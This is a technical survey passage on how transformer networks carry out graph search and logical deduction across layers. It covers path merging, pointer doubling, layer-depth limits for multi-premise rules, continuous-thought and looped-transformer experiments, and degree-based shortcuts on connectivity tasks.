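The claim that the network searches from every vertex has less support than the claim that it merges. The criterion covers only vertices on the path from the start to the goal. In the running example, these are A, B, C, D and E, so the result would be the same whether or not F's set ever gained H. The recovery method could also miss a merge of F and G, because its last step would discard the operation if nothing from the merge affected the answer.

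Without a causal mask, every position can read the goal from the first layer on, so the network could in principle favour vertices connected to the goal. If it doesn't, merging everywhere is arguably the natural outcome, since a head that merges C with D should treat F and G in the same way unless something tells the two pairs apart. Looking for H in F's vector when the goal is E would test more directly whether paths merge at every vertex.

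An appendix to the study examines the direction of the search, again only along the path. For 100 examples with a lookahead of nine, Saparov and colleagues recorded which vertex each vertex on the path copied from. In the fully balanced network, vertices mostly copied from one step earlier on the path in layers 1 and 2, two steps earlier in layer 3 and four steps earlier in layer 4. In the running example, E would copy from D in layers 1 and 2, C in layer 3 and A in layer 4. This network therefore seems to work backward from the goal and to store at each vertex the vertices that can reach it. The growing jumps are also good evidence for merging, since moving one edge per layer would not produce them.

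The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was less consistent. Layers 1 and 4 mostly worked backward, and layers 2 and 3 mostly forward. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting values of the weights.

*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) uses a different method and reports that transformers with a causal mask gradually combine relevant edges on path tasks, mostly in the first two layers when the graph is sparse and more often in the third when it is dense. This supports gradual merging in general, but not the specific claim that sets of reachable vertices double in reach.

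### Larger graphs, larger models and written search

Training became unreliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues varied the maximum graph size up to about 50 vertices and trained 14 eight-layer networks at each size, each with different random starting values. Most networks learned the task on small graphs, but almost none had learned it on the largest graphs after 236 million examples.

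Making the network bigger did not solve this. Among networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters, tested on graphs of up to 31 vertices, the larger ones reached an early plateau sooner but showed no consistent advantage in getting past it to a real solution. Networks with a causal mask and a newer position encoding gave similar results. Stating the edges as English sentences did not make large graphs easier either.

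Saparov and colleagues tried two ways of having the network write out its search. This might be expected to help, because the network then has to do much less in each forward pass.

- In depth-first search, the network follows one branch until it can go no further and then backtracks. It receives the graph and the list of vertices visited so far, and predicts the next one. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tested, which suggests that the number of layers need not grow with the graph. The task still became harder to learn on larger graphs. Bigger networks learned from fewer examples, but each example cost more computation, which cancelled the benefit.
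- In selection-inference, the network alternates between choosing a visited vertex that still has an unvisited child and naming such a child. Networks again struggled on larger graphs, and more parameters did not help. They did well at choosing the vertex and badly at naming the child.

The second result is surprising because naming a child only requires finding one edge in the prompt and checking that its target is not on the visited list. This suggests that having too few layers for deep search was not the only problem.

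In a separate depth-first search experiment, the researchers inserted blank tokens at random places in the training data's lists of visited vertices. This raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.87 at a backtracking distance of 15, the longest they tested, but it did not help networks learn to search larger graphs.

### Later results

From these experiments, Saparov and colleagues concluded that larger models trained in the standard way would not learn to search robustly. They named curriculum learning, which trains on easy problems before hard ones, as one possible remedy.

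*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) questions how general the test was. It points out that the supposedly more general graphs are still closely related to star graphs, and finds that features specific to star tasks contribute to their difficulty. Failure on these tasks may therefore be weaker evidence about search in general than the paper's title implies.

Rameshkumar, Saparov and colleagues tested language models that write out long chains of reasoning. On an existing benchmark of graph problems, OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 96%, but the benchmark's average lookahead is below two. On new problems with lookaheads of 2 to 800, the accuracy of such models started high and then dropped abruptly as the lookahead grew. The models are from early 2025, so the point at which they failed is out of date.

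Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn written depth-first search from suitably chosen training examples and then apply it to unseen graphs. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for trees that the model has to explore as it goes. Training on trees of depth one and then depth two is enough for the model to succeed on much deeper ones. Both results concern simplified settings, but they show that the difficulty of learning to search is not built into the architecture.

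The most direct reply comes from Saparov's own group. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained language models to name the next step of a proof written in fictional vocabulary, without writing any reasoning first. They raised the maximum lookahead gradually, each time only after the model got 98% of recent examples right.

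With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. When trained on the full range from the start, it reached only about 45%. For maximum lookaheads of up to 128, still far beyond the 20 steps of the original experiments, it reached 98% even without the curriculum, but this required more compute.

Larger models now did better as well. Huang and colleagues trained four Pythia models, which differ mainly in their number of parameters, from 160 million to 2.8 billion. After equal amounts of computation, the models had mastered lookaheads of 9, 44, 58 and 94, from smallest to largest. The earlier finding that size makes no difference therefore does not hold under these training conditions. It came from networks with at most 60 million parameters and no pretraining. Pretraining accounts for only part of the improvement,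 since a version of Qwen3-0.6B that started from random weights still reached a lookahead of 61 with the curriculum.

Progress slowed as the lookahead grew, and a curve with a ceiling fit the results better than one without. The estimated ceilings were 51, 82 and 235 for the three larger Pythia models and 324 for Qwen3-0.6B. The higher estimates are uncertain because those models were still some way from levelling off. The problems were also narrower than the balanced graphs. The deepest had only two branches, one right and one wrong, and progress was much slower when Huang and colleagues allowed three or four.

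Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it cannot search 256 steps ahead in one forward pass by following one edge per layer from a single starting point. It must cover parts of the chain in parallel or use some regularity in the problems. Path merging would be fast enough, since eight doublings cover 256 edges. However, Huang and colleagues did not examine the model's internal computation, so it is still unknown whether the model merges paths.

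## Rules with several premises and the number of layers they need

Path merging is fast because joining two one-premise rules always produces another one-premise rule. Joining rules with several premises can produce a rule with even more premises, and in theory deduction with such rules can need many more layers.

### Doubling a chain

The technique behind path merging is older than transformers, and computer scientists call it pointer doubling or pointer jumping. In the simplest case, every statement v has a pointer p(v) to the one statement that follows from it. In each round, all statements simultaneously replace their pointer with the pointer of the statement they point to:

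p(v) at round t+1 = p(p(v)) at round t.

As in path merging, each round doubles the distance covered, so a chain of δ rules takes log₂ δ rounds, rounded up. Six rules take three rounds, and 1,000 rules take ten.

If several rules lead from the same statement, a set of reachable statements replaces the pointer. Thirty statements allow only 30 × 29 = 870 different one-premise rules, so a small table with one yes-or-no entry per ordered pair can hold the results of every merge.

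### Composing rules with two premises

In the original running example, J follows from C∧G→J. C goes back to the fact A through A→B and B→C, and G goes back to the fact F through F→G. Substituting these rules into C∧G→J gives five new rules:

- replacing C alone gives B∧G→J and A∧G→J;
- replacing G alone gives C∧F→J;
- replacing both gives B∧F→J and A∧F→J.

One premise has three choices and the other has two, so six rules now conclude J where the prompt had one. Only A∧F→J applies directly to the given facts. Sets of reachable statements can't replace these rules because they don't record that J needs both A and F.

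The new rules still have two premises each because the rules substituted into C∧G→J have only one each. If C and G each needed two premises, through M∧N→C and R∧S→G, the composed rule would be M∧N∧R∧S→J. When every rule has two premises and all the premises are different, each merge squares the number of premises, so a composed rule has 4 premises if it covers two rounds of forward chaining, 16 if it covers four, and 256 if it covers eight. With three premises per rule, the numbers are 9, 81 and 6,561.

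In a small problem the same premises keep reappearing, so no rule gets that long. Even so, 30 statements allow about 16 billion possible rules if any set of the other statements can serve as premises, compared with 870 if each rule has one premise.

Vompa and Tammet call this kind of composition rule synthesis. They note that eliminating the intermediate statements in the right order can keep the composed rules short. However, finding the best order is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no efficient general method for it.

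Forward chaining avoids the problem because it only marks each statement as established or not, which takes 30 marks for 30 statements. However, it needs δ rounds.

Some rules with several premises still allow a faster method. *The parallel complexity of single rule logic programs* identifies some classes of multi-premise rules that have fast parallel algorithms and a wide class that probably does not. The rule "if X is an ancestor of Y and Y is an ancestor of Z, then X is an ancestor of Z" has two premises but only joins paths. Known facts can also simplify a rule. Once G is established, C∧G→J works like C→J and can become part of a chain. If all but one of the premises of each rule become known early, the problem can be shortened almost as easily as a one-premise chain.

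### What theory establishes about layers

Pointer doubling suits transformers because all positions can exchange information within one layer. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a transformer can simulate many computers that work separately and exchange messages in rounds, using roughly one layer per round. Known algorithms for such computers therefore yield a transformer that finds the connected parts of a graph. The number of layers grows with log D, where D is the largest distance between two nodes in the same connected part.

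They also prove that substantially fewer layers are not enough unless the network is very wide. This result depends on the conjecture that the message-passing systems need about log N rounds to distinguish one ring of N vertices from two rings of half that size.

The edges in these graphs work in both directions, whereas a rule works in only one. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues construct networks for both cases, with depth that grows logarithmically with the size N of the graph. For undirected graphs, the length of the vectors can grow as slowly as any small power of N. For directed graphs, which correspond to one-premise rules, their construction needs vectors whose length grows slightly faster than the square root of N.

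In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal handle directed graphs by adding blank tokens as working space. For n vertices, their network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. Its input lists all n² possible edges and adds n³ blank tokens, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end. For the 41-vertex graphs in Saparov and colleagues' experiments, this construction would need 30 layers and almost 69,000 blank tokens. Saparov and colleagues trained a network that solved a closely related task with six layers and an input of at most 128 tokens. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it is a poor guide to how many layers a trained network needs or how it uses them.

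Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky also trained networks, using a task that isolates following pointers. In the sequence "b a e b c a b e b d e a", the first hop goes from the final a back to the previous a, then to the letter after it, b. The second hop goes from that b back to the previous b, then to the letter after it, c. They prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down.

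Sanford and colleagues then trained networks with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five handled up to 8 and six handled up to 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also matched intermediate results of the construction. This is good evidence that training can produce doubling, at least when each position has only one possible continuation. They leave open why training finds such solutions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* shows that the outcome depends on the training data even when the network has enough layers.

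The main theoretical result about rules with several premises, which logicians call Horn clauses, is that deciding whether a query follows from them is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, explain that P-complete problems appear to lack highly parallel solutions. A fast parallel method for one of them would give one for every problem in P.

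Comparing rules to logic gates shows why the extra premises matter. The rule C∧G→J acts like an AND gate, which switches J on when both C and G are on. The two rules C→J and G→J together act like an OR gate. Rules with several premises can therefore describe any circuit built from AND and OR gates, including circuits in which each gate depends on the previous gate's result. One-premise rules can only describe circuits of OR gates, and evaluating those is only a reachability problem.

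*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* concludes that no transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically with input length can solve all deduction problems of this kind, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution.

Unlike the constructions, this limit applies to any weights, including trained ones. But it concerns the hardest problems as their size grows without bound. It does not directly apply to problems with 30 statements and six rounds, since a wide enough network could in principle store all the answers. It also does not show that each round of forward chaining needs its own layer, because a method that handled two rounds per layer would be consistent with the limit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained networks need more layers for rules with several premises.

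### A network trained on answers and written proofs

Vompa and Tammet trained networks to predict whether a query is provable, using problems with up to 30 statements, logical depths of up to six, and rules with one to three premises. The training generator draws facts, rules and a query at random, then computes the answer by forward chaining. The researchers balanced the data by depth and answer, and added copies of the problems altered to have the opposite answer, to make surface features less useful.

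Most of their tests use problems from a different generator. It sorts the statements into levels, assigns each one a truth value, and then creates rules from each level to the next that are consistent with those values. Finally, it adds distracting rules. The resulting graphs have an underlying layered structure that the training graphs lack. A network that had learned only the statistics of random graphs should do badly on them.

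The standard network has eight layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of length 256. It has no feed-forward networks, because they did not consistently help. Every position in the problem can attend to every other, and each token carries labels that identify it as part of a fact, a premise, a conclusion or the query. These labels reduce the early computation the network needs to put the rules together.

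Each training sequence contains a problem, a direct answer and a written forward-chaining proof. A solver writes the proof by repeatedly applying the first rule that yields something new, and stops when it has derived the query or when no rule applies. An attention mask lets the direct answer and the proof attend to the problem but not to each other. The network must therefore produce the direct answer without access to any written steps, but it uses the same weights for both tasks.

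Training on written proofs greatly improved accuracy. On layered problems within the trained depth, the eight-layer network answered 85.7% correctly without writing any steps. An otherwise identical network trained without written proofs reached 65.6%, and one trained with them but with a causal mask reached 77.7%. When the standard network wrote out its steps, it reached 97.4%.

### One premise compared with three

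Vompa and Tammet tested the trained networks on problems where every rule has the same number of premises, to separate the effect of the number of premises from that of depth. The table gives the proportion of correct direct answers at a logical depth of five, with vectors of length 256. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Layers | Random graphs, 1 premise | Random graphs, 2 premises | Random graphs, 3 premises | Layered graphs, 1 to 3 premises |
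|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

A four-layer network has too few layers for five rounds of forward chaining at one round per layer. It still scores 0.92 with one-premise rules, where merging is possible, but only 0.65 with three-premise rules. An eight-layer network has enough layers for five rounds and scores 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. This pattern is expected if the network can shorten one-premise chains but has to work through three-premise problems round by round.

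The two-layer result is harder to explain, because two doublings cover only four inferences, yet this network scores 0.84 at depth five and 0.85 at depth six. Some of its correct answers must come from another source, such as statistical features that remained in the random graphs, and the same source may also have raised the four-layer score. The one-premise and three-premise results being compared both use random graphs. On the layered graphs, even the eight-layer network scores only 0.69 at this depth.

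Vompa and Tammet also measured at which layer of the eight-layer network the answer settles. They rotated each layer's vectors to align them as closely as possible with the final layer's, then applied the network's output weights to see how strongly the vector at the query's position already indicated the correct answer. They treated the answer as settled once the lower quartile of this confidence had converged, meaning that about three-quarters of the problems had reached that level.

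The answer settled from about layer ⌈log₂ δ⌉ with one-premise rules, but only from about layer δ with three-premise rules. At depth δ = 6, these are layers 3 and 6. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the same trained network merges rules in the first case and chains forward in the second.

Unprovable queries complicate the one-premise result. The query K in the running example counts as having a depth of four, although no rule concludes K and checking the rules once is enough to reject it. A network could settle such queries early without merging anything, but they cannot account for the whole effect. Three-quarters of all queries settled early, so if half of the test queries are provable, as in the balanced data, at least half of the provable ones must have settled early too.

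Forward chaining explains the three-premise result better than problem size does. A one-premise proof of depth five contains five inferences, while a three-premise proof of the same depth can branch and contain many more. The answer might settle later because the problem is larger, but size alone would not predict a delay of about one layer for each extra round.

The number of premises is probably not the only factor. In a variant of the network that applies a single layer eight times, answers at a depth of six settled before the sixth repetition on random graphs, but only from about the sixth repetition onward on layered graphs. Yet the layered graphs average fewer premises per rule (1.68, against 2.00 for the random ones), and Vompa and Tammet had considered merging especially plausible on them. The unfamiliar structure may have slowed the network down, or prevented it from using a faster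 method it had learned on random graphs.

### From 8 to 128 layers

Adding layers almost eliminated the difference between direct answers and written reasoning, but only at the depths covered in training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on layered problems with up to 30 statements.

| Layers | Direct, depth up to 6 | Written, depth up to 6 | Direct, depth 7 to 12 | Written, depth 7 to 12 |
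|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Vompa and Tammet considered the gap closed when direct answers were within one percentage point of written reasoning at every depth, both in a given network and in all larger ones. For problems with up to 30 statements, this took 48 layers on layered problems and 16 on random ones. The gap also closed on problems with up to 60 statements, twice as many as in training, as long as the depth did not exceed six.

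At depths of 7 to 12, the gap between direct answers and written reasoning closed in only one of six test conditions, random problems with up to 60 statements, and only with 128 layers. In that condition, written reasoning was only 81.0% accurate, compared with 88.9% for direct answers. The extra layers still greatly improved direct answers beyond the trained depth, raising accuracy on layered problems from 62.7% to 93.2%.

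Adding heads or training passes did not have the same effect as adding layers. With 16 heads per layer instead of four, the eight-layer network reached 90.6% on layered problems within the trained depth. With four times as many passes through the training data, it reached 87.2%. Having enough layers for an algorithm helped only if training also led the network to one. When Vompa and Tammet left out the written proofs, extra layers did not help, and accuracy was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32.

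### Intermediate conclusions and unresolved puzzles

Applying the same probing method to every token of the problem tests whether the network's vectors distinguish provable statements from unprovable ones. Vompa and Tammet compared the results with those of a logic solver. Within the trained depth, the probe's F1 score rose as they added layers to the network, so the provability of intermediate statements became easier to decode.

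They interpret this as a trace of forward chaining, which marks every statement it establishes. The probe uses the network's own output weights, so it needs no trained classifier. Like other probes, it does not show that the direct answer depends on the information it finds.

Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that neither algorithm explains all their results, and they describe three puzzles.

- Forward chaining needs a number of layers proportional to the depth of the problem. Why did closing the gap take what they call an essentially exponential number?
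- Rule synthesis could explain why so much computation is necessary, because the number of composed rules can grow exponentially. Why did this computation have to come from more layers, and not from more heads?
- Joining A→B to B→C gives A→C without establishing B. If the network merges rules, why do intermediate statements become decodable as provable?

The strict criterion explains part of the first puzzle. With 16 layers, direct answers on layered problems scored only about two points below written reasoning, and the remaining layers removed the last errors. Vompa and Tammet also suggest that one inference may be spread over several layers, because the vectors store many features on top of one another and the network needs repeated operations to retrieve the right premises cleanly.

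For the other two, they suggest that the model may combine forward chaining and rule synthesis. It could, for example, first mark easy statements as established, use them to reduce rules such as C∧G→J to C→J, and then merge the resulting one-premise rules. This would leave marks on intermediate statements and still save layers. Their experiments do not test for this combination.

The written proofs in the training data make the signs of forward chaining harder to interpret. The network uses the same weights to write proofs and to answer directly, and it reads from the same problem tokens in both cases. Marks of provability at those tokens would help it choose the next line of a proof, so they could be there for that purpose even if the network made little use of them when answering directly. More generally, training a network to imitate forward chaining may make it resemble forward chaining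 internally, even if transformers do not naturally deduce that way. Networks trained without the proofs would be the obvious comparison, but they performed too poorly on the layered problems to show how a network succeeds without them.

This objection is much weaker against the one-premise result. The written proofs apply one rule at a time and never merge two, so the network could not have copied early settling from them. The proofs also seem to help networks that are too shallow to chain forward one round per layer. With one-premise rules at a depth of five, four-layer networks averaged 0.77 accuracy when trained without the proofs and 0.92 when trained with them. The networks trained without proofs varied so much between runs that this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the proofs do more than teach a network to repeat their steps one layer at a time.

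## Search carried out across continuous thoughts and repeated layers

Vompa and Tammet's networks improved with extra layers or written steps. A network can also do more sequential computation without either, by feeding its final vector back in as the next input or by passing its vectors through the same layers several times.

### Continuous thoughts

Normally, a model uses the vector at the last position to choose a token, which becomes the next input. In a continuous chain of thought, the model instead uses the vector itself, called a continuous thought, as the next input. After a set number of thoughts, often six, the model returns to ordinary text and answers.

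Each thought adds another sequential pass through all the network's layers between prompt and answer. A two-layer network with four thoughts can apply ten layers in succession, counting the pass that produces the answer. Pause tokens, which are meaningless filler, don't add sequential passes because the network processes them all in parallel.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes the two most studied methods for training models to reason with continuous thoughts. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts, stage by stage. CODI trains one model to answer both with written steps and with continuous thoughts, and to produce the same internal vector at one key position in both cases.

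A model that writes out its search has to follow one branch at a time, because each written step names one vertex. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a continuous thought can in principle represent several possible next steps at once, because it is not limited to a single word.

### Breadth-first search in a single vector

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that two layers are enough to make use of this. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph, two candidate vertices and a start vertex, and exactly one candidate is reachable from the start. If V_c is the set of vertices within c edges of the start, and u_v is the vector for vertex v, then thought number c is

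t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · (sum of u_v over all v in V_c).

The sum includes every vertex reached so far with equal weight. The vertex vectors are orthogonal, so the network can still detect which ones are present.

1. The first layer copies both ends of each edge to a marker token that follows the edge in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge whose source is in the sum, and adds the targets of those edges.
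3. The feed-forward network removes any vertex whose weight is below a threshold and makes the remaining weights equal.
4. The model rescales the result to length one and feeds it back as the next thought.

The running example has the edges A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, A→F, F→G, G→H and K→E. A is the start, and E and K are the candidates.

| State | Vertices in the sum | Weight of each | Edges it attends to next |
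|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1 | A→B, A→F |
| Thought 1 | A, B, F | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 | A→B, A→F, B→C, F→G |
| Thought 2 | A, B, C, F, G | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 | the same four, and C→D, G→H |

While the network computes thought 2, B and F enter the sum twice, once from thought 1 and once as targets of the edges from A, so step 3 has to even out the weights. Neither E nor K is in thought 2, so the network cannot answer yet. Thought 3 adds D and H, and thought 4 adds E. At the final answer token, the network compares the two candidates, E and K, with thought 4 and picks E, which has the larger weight.

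The search follows both branches from A in parallel but advances only one edge per thought, so it needs four thoughts to cover the four edges to E, whereas path merging needed two merges. It also searches exhaustively from A, so F, G and H enter the sum even though they are not on the path to E.

For a graph in which no shortest path is longer than D edges, about D continuous thoughts are enough. The best known result for written steps with a fixed number of layers needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of vertices. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether written reasoning needs that many. The vectors must be long enough to represent every vertex distinctly, so their length grows with the vocabulary.

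### Whether trained models use the parallel search

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network from random weights on ProsQA, a set of reachability problems phrased as statements about invented categories. It solved nearly all of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same network solved about 75% when it wrote out its steps, and a 12-layer version that did the same solved 83%.

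The network's attention broadly matched the construction's prediction, but the weights were far from equal. At the fourth thought, edges from unreachable vertices had an average attention score of 0.12, edges from reachable ones 0.29, and edges on the correct path 2.23. The network had therefore learned to favour one branch while still giving some attention to the others. A second network, trained to output randomly chosen vertices at the right distance, developed a similar preference, so being shown the correct path at every stage of training does not fully explain it.

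*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) suggests why several branches survive training. In a simplified two-layer network, the strength with which a thought favours matching edges stays bounded during training, so attention does not collapse onto a single branch.

Models that start from pretrained weights behave differently. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) applied Coconut to both kinds of model, then removed the continuous thoughts at test time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on versions of ProsQA.

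| Model | Initial weights | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | pretrained | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | pretrained | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | pretrained | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers | random | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 8 layers | random | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers | random | 91.2 | 34.1 |

Continuous thoughts were hardly necessary for the pretrained models. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the most strongly represented vertex before the first thought and remained so throughout. In the two-layer network with random initial weights, the next vertex on the path was usually represented most strongly, but its incorrect neighbours were also substantially represented.

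The drop to 13.8% probably overstates how much the thoughts contribute. That figure is far below chance, which suggests that the network often output neither candidate. During training, it had to output an earlier vertex on the path when it had fewer thoughts, so it may have done the same when it had none.

The network's width mattered more than its depth. With about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer network with vectors of length 768 reached 96.0%, while a 12-layer network with vectors of length 320 reached 72.4%. The 12-layer network scored only 2.4 points lower without continuous thoughts. These results fit the construction, which needs long vectors but only two layers.

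Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion about pretrained models with a different test. They trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Coconut and CODI, then cut off the sequence of six thoughts early. On ProsQA and a similar set of logic problems, the models rarely needed any thoughts to reach their final answer, whereas models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it.

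Coconut's apparent benefit came from its training and not from extra computation at test time. GPT-2 scored 98.0% on ProsQA with Coconut and only 76.0% when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained it to answer directly, but only Coconut's training included the correct reasoning steps. They therefore trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with continuous thoughts. In these models, direct answers were exactly as accurate as Coconut's on both sets of logic problems and within 0.4 points of CODI's.

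A control experiment by Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, supports this. They trained GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut but replaced the continuous thoughts with pause tokens, so the model never fed a vector back as input. The model solved 95.4% of ProsQA problems, compared with 98.0% for Coconut, and showed the same apparent signs of breadth-first search.

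Thoughts do matter for arithmetic. Without them, the accuracy of Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on school-level word problems. On similar problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could read a complete correct calculation from the thoughts in 65% to 93% of correctly answered cases, depending on the model, if the calculation could also take numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the thoughts, the rate was only 8% to 17% for three of the four models. They note that finding a calculation does not prove that the model used it.

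In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) provide the best causal evidence for search. They trained four-layer networks from random weights on paths of 3 to 6 edges, with six continuous thoughts and no written steps. One network had to answer from its thoughts without access to the prompt. It remained the most accurate on paths of 7 to 12 edges, while versions without continuous thoughts relied largely on local features of the graph.

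Cheng and Zhang swapped the targets of two edges at the same distance from the start, so that the other candidate became the right answer. They then moved one thought from the altered problem into the original. An early thought switched the network's answer when the swapped edges were near the start, but only later thoughts did so when the edges were further away. A search moving outward from the start should produce this pattern, and a control network with pause tokens did not show it.

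They also found that 8 of the network's 20 attention heads and feed-forward networks were enough to reproduce 90.9% of its choices on longer paths, compared with 55.8% for random sets of eight. One of the heads matches the source of an edge and retrieves its target, much as the second layer does in Zhu and colleagues' work.

With six thoughts, the network handled up to 12 edges, and its accuracy barely changed with five or seven, so it does not follow exactly one edge per thought. It could follow more than one edge as each thought passes through the four layers, but it could also have joined some edges while reading the prompt.

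### A long calculation with six thoughts

Reachability problems can have many branches, which makes it hard to tell how many inferences each thought performs. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, removed the branches by training CODI on a calculation with only one possible sequence of results. The first result s₁ is the first input, and each later one is

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50),

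where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. From the inputs 7, 10 and 3, the results are 7, then 21 (from 71), then 14 (from 64). This problem has two hops and one intermediate result, 21. The network had three layers, two attention heads per layer and six thoughts.

In two-hop problems, the intermediate result could be read from all six thoughts, but only the earliest ones had much effect on the answer. Liang and Pan replaced the vector for one thought with the corresponding vector from a problem that had a different intermediate result but the same last input. The network switched to the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases when they replaced the first thought, 71.5% for the second and 0.5% for the fifth. The last input bypassed the thoughts and joined the intermediate result at the position that produces the answer.

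With three hops, both intermediate results appeared in most training runs. From four hops on, only the last intermediate result, or sometimes the last two, could be read reliably, and this still held at 31 hops. Giving the network between 1 and 20 thoughts did not lengthen the series of results.

Liang and Pan's explanation is that the network often doesn't need the whole history. If the first input in the example were 12 instead of 7, the next result would still be 21, because 121 and 71 leave the same remainder when divided by 50. Multiplying by 10 erases the difference, and 29 of the 49 possible inputs erase information in this way because they share a factor with 50. The answer therefore often depends mostly on the last few inputs.

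When a prime number such as 41 replaces 50, no step erases information. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary functions and varied how many of them erased information.

Liang and Pan's explanation for the missing results is more convincing than the alternative, that the network merges steps without computing the results in between. Such merging is possible because two steps of this calculation combine into a single step of the same general form, just as A→B and B→C combine into A→C. But it would work equally well with a prime number, where the network failed. Under either explanation, six thoughts do not correspond to six inferences.

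### Repeating the same layers

A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer, does extra computation within a single token position by applying a block of L layers R times, so its vectors pass through L × R layers in total. Vompa and Tammet's variant, which repeats one layer, is a small example.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested four-layer blocks on facts the network had memorised during training. The prompt contains only a question, such as who is the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The network must recall that the performer is John Lennon and then recall his spouse. In an ordinary transformer, the second fact may be stored only in early layers, which have already run by the time the network identifies Lennon. A looped network runs those layers again.

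The experiment used 40,000 facts about invented entities. Training included every fact on its own, but 5% of them never appeared in a two-hop training question. On questions that combined two of these held-out facts, a network without loops failed completely. An ordinary eight-layer network also failed completely, though it often found the intermediate entity. Networks with two or more loops learned to answer these questions, but only long after they had memorised the training data.

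To train the network on longer chains, Kohli and colleagues added one hop each time accuracy reached 95%. With eight loops, the network learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, or two hops per loop. Seven loops were also enough for 16 hops, so the number of loops, like the number of thoughts, does not determine the number of inferences.

Extra loops at test time extended the range further, up to 24 hops for the network trained with eight loops. Too many loops made the answers worse, an effect known as overthinking. The network's preference for the correct entity peaked and then declined, and the peak was lower for longer chains.

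These questions name every relation in order, so there is only one chain to follow. The experiments show that repeating layers helps a network follow longer chains, but they don't test whether it would use the extra passes to search several branches in parallel.

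## Node degree as a substitute for connectivity

Extra layers and continuous thoughts give a network room to search, but training does not always lead it to do so. On graph problems, a network can often score well by counting each vertex's edges, known as its degree, instead of searching for a path. In a random graph, two vertices of high degree usually belong to the same large connected part, so degree predicts connectivity fairly well.

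### High accuracy without a general method

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (ICML 2026), Ye, Fu, Jia and Sharan trained two-layer transformers on random undirected graphs with 20 vertices, where each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. The network had to decide whether a path connected each pair of vertices, and its answer for a graph counted as correct only if every pair was right.

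The network was trained on a billion graphs, each used only once, out of more than 10^57 possible ones. Its accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs but fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices. The same happened with two separate cliques, groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other. Other training settings and more layers did not help.

### Why each layer can triple the distance

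To find out whether the architecture caused the problem, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified network called a disentangled transformer. It has no feed-forward networks, and each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding the two together, which makes the computation easier to trace.

Let M be a table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two vertices and a 1 for each vertex paired with itself. Because every vertex counts as its own neighbour, the entry for i and j in the matrix power M^k is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges joins them. The network starts from h₀ = [I, M], in which row i is the vector for vertex i and the identity matrix I labels the vertices. Each layer then computes

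h_ℓ = [h_(ℓ−1), (1/n) · ReLU(h_(ℓ−1) W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)ᵀ) · h_(ℓ−1)],

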